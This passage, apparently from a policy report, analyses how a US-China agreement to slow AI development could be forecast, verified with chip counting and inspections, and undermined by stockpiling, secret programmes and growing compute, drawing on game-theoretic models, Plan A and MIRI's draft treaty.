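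*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) offers a way around that problem by rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In its first study, people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate on questions whose answers could be checked as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes using the method to judge how much various policies would reduce the risk of human extinction, a task similar to estimating a treaty's effect.

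But success on questions with answers is only indirect evidence about questions without them. If all the forecasters share a mistaken theory of arms control, they will score well by predicting each other. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) finds that markets that settle on traders' own forecasts, rather than an outside answer, reward honesty only if the traders start from the same beliefs, and people who forecast Chinese and American intentions clearly start from different ones.

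Even so, it would be worth asking forecasters for the direct estimate as well as the conditional one. If a forecaster gave 56% and 80% as the conditional figures and 75% and 78% as the direct ones, readers would know that the forecaster attributed most of the 24-point gap between the conditional figures to the circumstances in which governments sign.

### Forecasts that seldom get scored

Suppose forecasters answered 100 conditional pairs, each about a different agreement with a 9% chance of happening. On average, only nine of the "if yes" branches would be scored. With nine outcomes, a true rate of 56% has a standard error of about 17 points, so it would be very hard to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one. There also aren't 100 comparable AI agreements to ask about. Even perfect scores would only confirm the 56% and the 80%, which are correct in the example but don't measure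 the agreement's effect.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* notes that in a real-money market, a trader who can earn 4% in a savings account has little reason to make a bet that will probably be cancelled. Suppose a contract on a race, conditional on an AI agreement, costs 50 cents, and a trader is certain that the race would happen. The trader would make 50 cents if the bet stood, but with a 9% chance of that, the expected profit is 4.5 cents. The same 50 cents would earn 6.2 cents in the savings account over three years. Unless the market paid interest, the price could stay at 50 cents even if every trader knew it was wrong.

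There is little evidence on how conditional markets perform in practice. In the mid-2000s, the carmaker Ford let employees bet on whether customers would like certain features if the company tested them. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* quotes a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, which found that the prices were much too optimistic except for the most popular features. The traders may have assumed that managers would test a feature only if they knew something good about it, which would be selection bias of the kind described above. But Ford may have cancelled some bets that the researchers counted as failures, so the case is suggestive at best.

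### How a crisis scenario moves the answers

A conditional question asks people to imagine something before they answer, and what they imagine can bias their answer. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small test of this with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI. All of them estimated the chance of four kinds of US-China cooperation over the next 100 years.

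About half of the participants, chosen at random, first read a story in which they were the American president. China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and China planned to give it control of the country's systems, including military ones, within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and 38% of these participants said they would authorise it.

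| Event within 100 years | Without the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual, robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates rose, and a combined test gave p = 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time. The story contained no real-world news, so it gave nobody new evidence. It may have reminded people how bad a conflict could be and made cooperation seem more necessary, which doesn't mean that cooperation is more likely.

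The experiment's author calls it a small pilot. With about 21 people in each group, the 38% who authorised a strike were about eight people, and a few unusual answers could have produced much of the difference. People who follow a LessWrong channel have probably thought about AI disasters far more than most. The design also can't separate the effect of reading about a crisis from the effect of having to decide on a strike. The experiment didn't include questions about a race with and without an agreement, so it can't show how framing would affect that comparison.

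It is still a reason for care, because a shift of five to nine points is as large as many of the effects forecasters would be trying to estimate. A treaty-and-race survey could vary the wording at random and give the two branches to different groups. If the estimated chance of a race with an agreement moved by six points when the question mentioned an accident everyone already knew about, an estimated six-point benefit from the agreement would mean very little.

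## How an agreement could slow a race: verification and time to respond

Forecasts alone can't show what an agreement would cause, so anyone who expects one to slow a race has to explain how. The usual explanation is that each government speeds up because it fears the other will, and would have less reason to hurry if it could see the other holding back. An agreement can work this way only if governments can check each other's AI development without making themselves easier to attack, and if they would have time to act on what they found.

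### Why two governments race when neither wants to

In a "security dilemma", one state's efforts to protect itself provoke a response from another that leaves both worse off. A simple game shows how this could happen with AI. A leading country and a follower each choose whether to pause or advance. The illustrative payoffs below come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause in AI development. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

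| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The leader does better by advancing, whatever the follower does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the follower pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the follower advances. The follower faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

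These numbers come from a model in which each country values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at another 4. The two split that control evenly unless only one advances. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Pausing together gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and racing gives each 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

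Inspections lower the expected payoff from cheating. If a country breaks a joint pause and its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts and the cheater's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. If the probability of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than the 2.5 from keeping the pause once p is above 32%. Inspections can therefore make restraint possible even if the governments don't trust each other and some violations go undetected. They don't guarantee it, because a government that expects the other to cheat gains nothing by pausing alone.

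Older models of AI races suggest that some kinds of openness can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. In that model, the risk of disaster can rise when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know more about each other's capabilities. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that information about a rival can calm a race, but can make it worse if it shows that the two are nearly level. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

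Forecasters expect the American lead to be only about two months, which matters for the design of inspections. A report that China was keeping to a limit would reassure Washington, but it might not do so if it also showed exactly how close China was to catching up.

### Why arms control is rare

States could make cheating much easier to catch by letting inspectors in, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't be the only reason states rarely agree to arms control, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by giving its rival enough access. But access also reveals other things. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

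Their model has one state that could arm and another that watches it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of gaining new weapons. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. That probability is low if the watching state relies on spies and satellites, and higher if the first state admits inspectors. In return for restraint, the watching state offers a better settlement of whatever the two are arguing about. Leaving out a discount for future periods, the first state keeps its promise if

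[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it limits how large a reward the watching state can offer. The bracketed term is the chance that cheating is discovered and the cheating state loses that reward. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished.

This sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, above which the watching state has learned so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If spies and satellites already meet the minimum, the two states can agree without inspections. If they don't, a deal needs a level of inspection between the minimum and the maximum. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

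The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat or slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a violation would leave both sides where they would have been without a deal. This result depends partly on the assumption that the cost of inspections is negligible, which Gan drops.

#### The evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

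Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings: Iraq's weapons programmes from 1990 to 2003, competition between the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. For the Cold War, they compare two pairs of negotiations, each with a failed first attempt and a later success. They do not count how many possible agreements states made or missed, so the cases are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it decides the outcome.

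Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide, but senior American officials took its refusals as evidence of guilt.

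In the interwar years, governments agreed to limit large warships because spies and reporters could see them being built. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

In the first Cold War pair, better spying reduced the need for inspections. A 1964 proposal to freeze the number of missiles would have needed inspections that neither side really wanted. By the time of the 1972 agreement, satellites could count launchers. Coe and Vaynman explain that the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could not count the missiles themselves.

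The second pair concerns intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and hard to track by satellite. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", until their colleagues in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access. Critics objected that even a breakfast cereal factory would be open to inspection. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower checks. At one Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a similar permitted one, inspectors used a sensor that could tell the two apart without opening the container and revealed little else.

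War on the Rocks, a national security website, draws on a wider range of agreements and concludes that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones, though it too stresses the balance between transparency and secrecy.

#### What this means for AI

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, AI is partly easy and partly hard to inspect. Large data centres are difficult to hide, and private companies own most of those in the United States. But the same chips can be used to run a chatbot, design a weapon or analyse intercepted messages. Counting chips is less intrusive than checking how they are used, because an inspector checking their use might have to examine the computations themselves, which could expose military secrets or let the rival copy a valuable model.

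*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off among the main difficulties, along with the problem of proving a negative. A country can show inspectors what happens in a declared data centre, but it can't easily prove that it has no others.

### How long a rival has to respond

A government that catches its rival cheating also needs time to respond. Gan's model, published in November 2026, calculates how much time that government would have and how this changes during a pause.

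*How the follower catches up.* The follower makes progress in two ways: through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. If its own research has speed a, the gap between the two is G, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of that gap each month, the follower advances at a + δG. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less left to copy. The follower then draws level after

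T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its lag, because it closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own slower research.

If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. The leader's response window is therefore the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart. The main example sets the restart time at zero. Gan assumes a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond if the leader cheats.

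In the model, monitoring discovers a violation at random, at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating becomes unattractive when that chance reaches 32%, which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is about 0.032 a month, so a discovery would take 31 months on average. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher in a joint pause than in a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, the shortest window that still deters cheating is 6.9 months.

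| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries would agree to a monitored pause until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. By month 24, both would rather race, which is worth 1.0 to each, than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they would still agree at month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies because the planned 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never agree to start the pause.

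#### Why more compute shortens the window

Pausing AI development doesn't stop either country from installing chips, which companies still want for serving customers. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has the same AI as at the beginning but 16 times the compute, so its own research goes four times as fast.

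An observer tracking only each country's AI capabilities would see no change. Negotiators might require inspectors to catch any violation within a year, which would be fast enough at the start. But a follower that began cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader in 8.6 months, so inspectors could meet their deadline and still catch the violation too late.

If compute doubled every three months, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting development would have the same effect.

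The two countries' relative strength matters too. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not agree on a pause unless monitoring became cheaper. Forecasters expect a two-month American lead, which is shorter than the one in Gan's example, so the real window could well be shorter too.

An agreement could also last longer if both countries committed to equal safety research and inspectors checked it, because the pause would then be safer and so worth more to each of them. In Gan's illustration, this extends cooperation to month 25.5.

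#### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents these dates as the results of an example, not as predictions of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are assumptions. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Gan uses those two figures to calculate what share of progress comes from diffusion.

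Whether and when a pause works depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe in a race. That risk is 40% in the game but 80% in the scenario behind Gan's model of AI progress. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting, because joining the race would be so dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and the pause then works only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28% risk, both countries have less to gain from a pause, and cooperation ends almost immediately.

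The model also treats getting overtaken as a decisive loss. But if the follower cheats undetected from the first day, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or coercion.

Even with enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable on average, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. A cautious government would probably want cheating to succeed much less often. Gan's model also counts only the money spent on monitoring, so it leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Cheaper sensors would not help if a government believed they were being used to spy on its army.

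The general mechanism is more convincing than any of the dates. A pause that is safe in its first year may become unsafe by its third if compute keeps growing and a government can quickly return it to AI research.

### Two designs for a verified agreement

#### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Kokotajlo and his colleagues published on 9 July 2026, calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

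The two countries make their agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, explains how each could be sure that the other was complying:

- *New chips.* Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both sides would check.
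- *Existing chips.* Most are in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace most of the rest through sales records. The plan's authors think they could find 98.5% of all AI chips.
- *Audited sites.* Both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it.

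Companies would keep training and selling AI, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI at that level to help make more advanced AI safe. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and checking would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

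By one estimate, a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's main example gives a much shorter time, partly because it assumes a cheating follower could secretly use its entire national programme. With only 1.5% of the compute, the follower's own research would run at about 12% of its normal speed, and Gan's simple formula would put the catch-up time at roughly 26 months instead of 12. The hidden stock would also stay the same size while the official one grew, so the window to respond would not keep shrinking. But a small project would be harder to find, which could shorten that window.

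A government could also break the deal openly by expelling the auditors and using all its chips at once, including those installed since the agreement began, which is the danger Gan describes. Plan A proposes making this build-up of chips reversible. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or both could build them in third countries, where an attack on them would be less likely to start a major war.

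#### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

A stricter design came out in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. It uses the total number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), to decide what is allowed:

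| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs as large as some that companies had already carried out by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale.

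Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips in monitored sites. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by studying supply chains and electricity use, and by listening to whistleblowers.

Better algorithms can make AI more capable without a larger training run, so the draft also restricts research. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on chips, because a few people working on an algorithm leave much less evidence than a data centre does.

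In Scher and colleagues' design, the United States and China would lead an executive council and pressure other countries to join. They said that a deal between the two without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. They thought their design would work technically if governments adopted it straight away, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

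Plan A is mostly a verified limit, with a halt partway through, while the Institute's draft would impose a halt from the start. Both require counting chips before controlling anything else.

### What inspectors could check now

Governments could begin counting chips without any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. A more advanced method would use features on the chips to confirm their location remotely, which would require fewer visits.

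Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Researchers have proposed building security features into the chips and attaching separate devices to them, so that if one method failed or somebody tampered with it, another could still reveal the violation. Ideally, such a device would work like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory and show that a training run was too large without revealing the model or its data.

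Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the plan's own assessment, work on physical inspection, preventing information leaks and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or is behind schedule.

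A country might try to avoid inspectors by spreading a training run across many small sites. The largest decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of the size of a leading model's training, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, and no government could use that many in secret. More efficient algorithms would make any limit based on compute easier to evade.

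If the two countries agreed on a verified limit in the next few years, they would probably have to start by counting chips and putting cameras in data centres, then add more precise checks as these became available. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That would save time if the two governments later wanted a limit.

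### Restraint without an agreement

A company or a country can also slow down by itself. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to develop the ability to "pace" AI's automation of its own research through international coordination. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

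If one company paused alone, its competitors could carry on. Even a sincere pause might therefore have little effect on the race, though it could make others more likely to pause too.

A whole country could do more. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In Gan's example, the leader can pause for 12 months, twice as long, because the follower loses much of its source of new ideas. If the leader spends that time on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

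Those figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing advanced AI removes the danger from the other's systems. Without that assumption, the risk is still 79% after a joint 24-month pause, because the second country later develops its own dangerous AI.

Some domestic rules could backfire. A cap on monthly risk would make the leader's AI safer if no other country were racing, but with a rival racing, it raises the global risk in Gan's model from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most when AI is already very powerful, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up.

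Fear of attack could also hold countries back, even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing its data centres. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to try for such a lead.

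But this kind of deterrence also depends on good information and enough time to respond. Without inspectors, governments would have to rely on spies to judge a rival's progress, and a mistake could start a war. They would also have reason to hide their data centres or build them underground, which would make the next warning harder to interpret.

The chance of a race without an agreement may therefore be well below 100%. The illustrative figure used earlier was 80%. The more often governments hold back for their own reasons, the lower that chance should be, and the less an agreement can reduce it. But a standoff based on sabotage might still count as a race under the question proposed for 2030, because it could lead both governments to spend much more on military AI.

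## How an agreement could speed a race or move it elsewhere

A limit on AI also creates incentives that work against it. A government that expects a cap has reason to build as much as it can before the cap takes effect, and then to invest in whatever the cap doesn't cover. Critics of Plan A, the slowdown that Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose, have worked out several of these effects in detail. Some could leave the world worse off than it would be with no agreement.

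### Building up before the limit begins

Negotiations take months or years, during which both sides can buy chips and start large training runs. The buildup helps them only if the treaty lets them keep what they build or inspectors never find it.

Plan A could accidentally reward such a build-up. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from the other side. Each country's share of these reserves would match its share of chips before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If negotiators measured holdings on the day of signing, chips bought the day before would increase a country's reserve.

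Hidden chips may be less of a problem. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that a government could give a secret project only about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal, even if it skilfully diverted chips in advance.

A jump in chip orders soon after talks began would be a warning sign of stockpiling, though companies already buy so many chips that only a sharp rise would be strong evidence. Negotiators could remove most of the incentive to stockpile by basing each country's allowance on the chips it held before the talks became public. Each government would then need to know where its chips were on that date. In his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave China unable to account for its own chips. China then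 couldn't prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal.

### Shifting effort to what the agreement allows

A cap on training runs leaves companies and armies with chips, engineers and money to use elsewhere, much as navies that had agreed to limit battleships built cruisers instead. This matters more when the permitted activity is a close substitute for the limited one.

A rule may be intended to shift compute from research and training to serving customers. Kokotajlo guesses that leading AI companies use about half their compute for research and training. He would like the United States to make them use 80% of their compute to serve customers, which he thinks might slow progress by 25–50% and make AI cheaper to use. This shift would be more worrying if the new customers were mostly armed forces.

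Better algorithms are a closer substitute for large training runs. One participant in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case a cap on compute would slow most of it too. Scher and colleagues don't rely on this effect and would restrict dangerous research directly. If models kept improving quickly while their training runs stayed the same size, that would suggest effort had moved into algorithms.

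Military use is the hardest to separate. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND. Civilian and military AI are so alike, and so widely used, that a state can easily pass off one as the other. Inspectors would therefore face an especially severe form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control.

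Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. These standards would help others see whether effort was moving into weapons, but they wouldn't limit that effort, and a government that wanted to cheat could leave the markings off.

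### Secret programmes

When one side slows down, a secret project on the other side needs less compute to overtake it. The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing a ban, although the United States had given up its own. A secret AI programme should be easier to find than a germ laboratory, because it would need large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity.

Kokotajlo argues against a complete halt because a small hidden project should stay behind the declared ones if they keep advancing, but will eventually pass them if they stop. His team has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In three or four, an international agreement shut down the great majority of data centres, but the United States, China or both continued in secret with a few smuggled chips. Those games ended before anyone could see who would have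 won. Players readily thought of cheating in this way, but that is weak evidence of what governments would do.

Kokotajlo argues that people who think a hidden site with 100,000 chips could build superintelligence within two years should expect today's much larger projects to do it in months, and so should be even more afraid of having no deal. That is a good argument for wanting a limit, but it doesn't make a hidden site easier to find.

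The plan's main safeguard within declared data centres is to publish research activity as it happens, because a company could wait for monthly auditors to leave before breaking the rules. Missing chips, unexplained electricity use or researchers who suddenly stopped publishing would be reasons to look for undeclared sites.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

In Gan's model, growing compute shortens the time to respond to a cheat. Davidson considers what would happen if the whole agreement collapsed. Under Plan A, the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses Plan A's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast.

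| Collapse in | Compute compared with the start | Speed-up | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 | Less than a day |

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time no matter how many chips are available. An experiment might need a week to produce results, for example. The exact speed-up is also uncertain. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the speed-ups would be 10-fold and 100-fold. Even then, a year's progress would take less than four days in 2040.

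Unused algorithms would also accumulate under Plan A. Companies could research new ones but would have to publish them, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could then adopt all the banned algorithms at once.

Whether this is a good reason to reject Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The other percentages below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the worst case, in which every such failure leads to a faster race.

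| | Risk with no deal | If the deal lasts | If it fails | Average risk with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 5% | 30% | 0.52 × 5% + 0.48 × 30% = 17% |
| Pessimist | 80% | 20% | 95% | 0.52 × 20% + 0.48 × 95% = 56% |

The optimist should reject the deal and the pessimist should take it, even though they agree on how likely it is to fail.

#### Making the new data centres destructible

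Plan A would let each country disable or destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The chips would need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working. In case somebody found a way round the codes, each country would also build its data centres within the other's reach, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in a country such as Canada.

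Davidson doubts that this would work fast enough. If an intelligence explosion took days, a country that needed days to detect it and respond would be too late. The cheating country could also copy its models and algorithms to another site before losing the data centres.

An even harder problem is whether any government would carry out the attack. Plan A depends on a government being willing to destroy its rival's data centres, knowing that it will lose its own in return, whereas nuclear deterrence works when neither side attacks. To prevent quick rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could replace them, and these might by then make up most of the physical economy.

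China would have a further reason not to punish an American violation. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If both sides lost their new data centres, they would fall back on their cold storage, where the American advantage is ten to one. Retaliating would therefore leave China weaker relative to the United States.

Other critics worry that the data centres would be destroyed for the wrong reasons. Friedman thinks their vulnerability could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis or during a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI breakthrough was under way. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might even destroy both sides' data centres to gain an advantage.

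Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge but says they should be, so that governments use this option only to prevent something worse. He also accepts that other governments might be "too chicken" to act if an American company had a plausible safety case. He still prefers that to today's race because those governments would have had years to study the risks.

That reply is reasonable if governments judge the danger correctly. But Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, and in that case nobody would see a reason to destroy anything. The threat is more useful against a country that openly breaks the deal.

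Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm more dangerous. It would also be hard to reconcile with the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in major military operations.

#### Limiting chips instead

Davidson would prefer a deal that stops the construction of data centres and chip factories and lets AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, governments would need years to build the extra compute. Changing course would also be easier, because adding chips later is simpler than persuading countries to destroy chips they already have.

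Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" but has three objections. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New kinds of AI may break existing safety methods in ways that larger versions of current models would not. And a safer design might need ten times as much compute, which countries would have only if they had kept building it.

Davidson accepts that software could leak to secret projects and isn't sure which approach is safer. The choice depends largely on whether governments would destroy the new data centres. If they probably wouldn't, limiting chips from the start looks better.

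### A closer contest

A pause gives the trailing side time to catch up. Plan A goes further by making research public and letting China's share of compute rise. The United States has ten times as much compute as China before the deal, but less than twice as much by 2040. If the agreement then failed, China would be much better placed to win the resulting race. Davidson fears this could lead to a global dictatorship, though he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of dictatorship.

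The race could also intensify if the two countries were nearly level, as some of the race models described earlier predict. Foreign policy experts surveyed this year worried more often about the opposite, that a treaty would concentrate advanced AI among fewer actors. Both could happen if the United States and China drew level while other countries fell behind.

Kokotajlo thinks some catching up is desirable, because he doesn't want one company or government to control all the most powerful AI. He argues that a six-month lead is much less dangerous if nobody is allowed an intelligence explosion. This is true only while the agreement lasts. A treaty could preserve the original ratio of compute between the countries, but China would have less reason to sign it.

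#### Countries outside the agreement

A deal between two countries could help a third that had enough chips and skilled researchers. Companies might also move there to avoid the limits. An early sign of this would be new data centres and laboratories in countries outside the deal, especially if they belonged to firms that had been building in the United States or China.

Astral Codex Ten plays down the danger that a US-China agreement would move the race elsewhere, arguing that no other country can do much with AI on its own. Plan A would offer other countries access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Kokotajlo expects that most major countries would have to join within a year or two.

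Friedman thinks they would demand more than that. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have leverage over the chip supply chain, and each could bargain for security guarantees or exemptions. Europe also complicates the plan to destroy data centres. Davidson notes that if some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones it could reach. China and Europe could instead decide to race together.

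Astral Codex Ten's assumption is reasonable for the first years of a deal, when chips are scarce. It weakens as Plan A spreads chips and published algorithms around the world.

### False reassurance from a weak agreement

An agreement that limits nothing can still do harm if people act as though it limits something. A legislature might decide that verification research is no longer urgent, or one army might keep people in control of its weapons because it wrongly believes the other is doing the same. When the truth comes out, the sense of betrayal could make the race worse.

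R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but opposes signing anything. The American think tank warns that a useful dialogue can drift into binding constraints that put countries willing to honour them at a disadvantage to those that aren't. Verification is the usual remedy, but the Shenzhen understanding on military AI has none. Officials who cited that understanding as a reason to spend less on monitoring Chinese forces would be making the mistake R Street warns about.

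So far American leaders have shown little sign of being reassured, as the tighter chip controls before the Shenzhen meeting suggest.

### Whether both sides would accept Plan A

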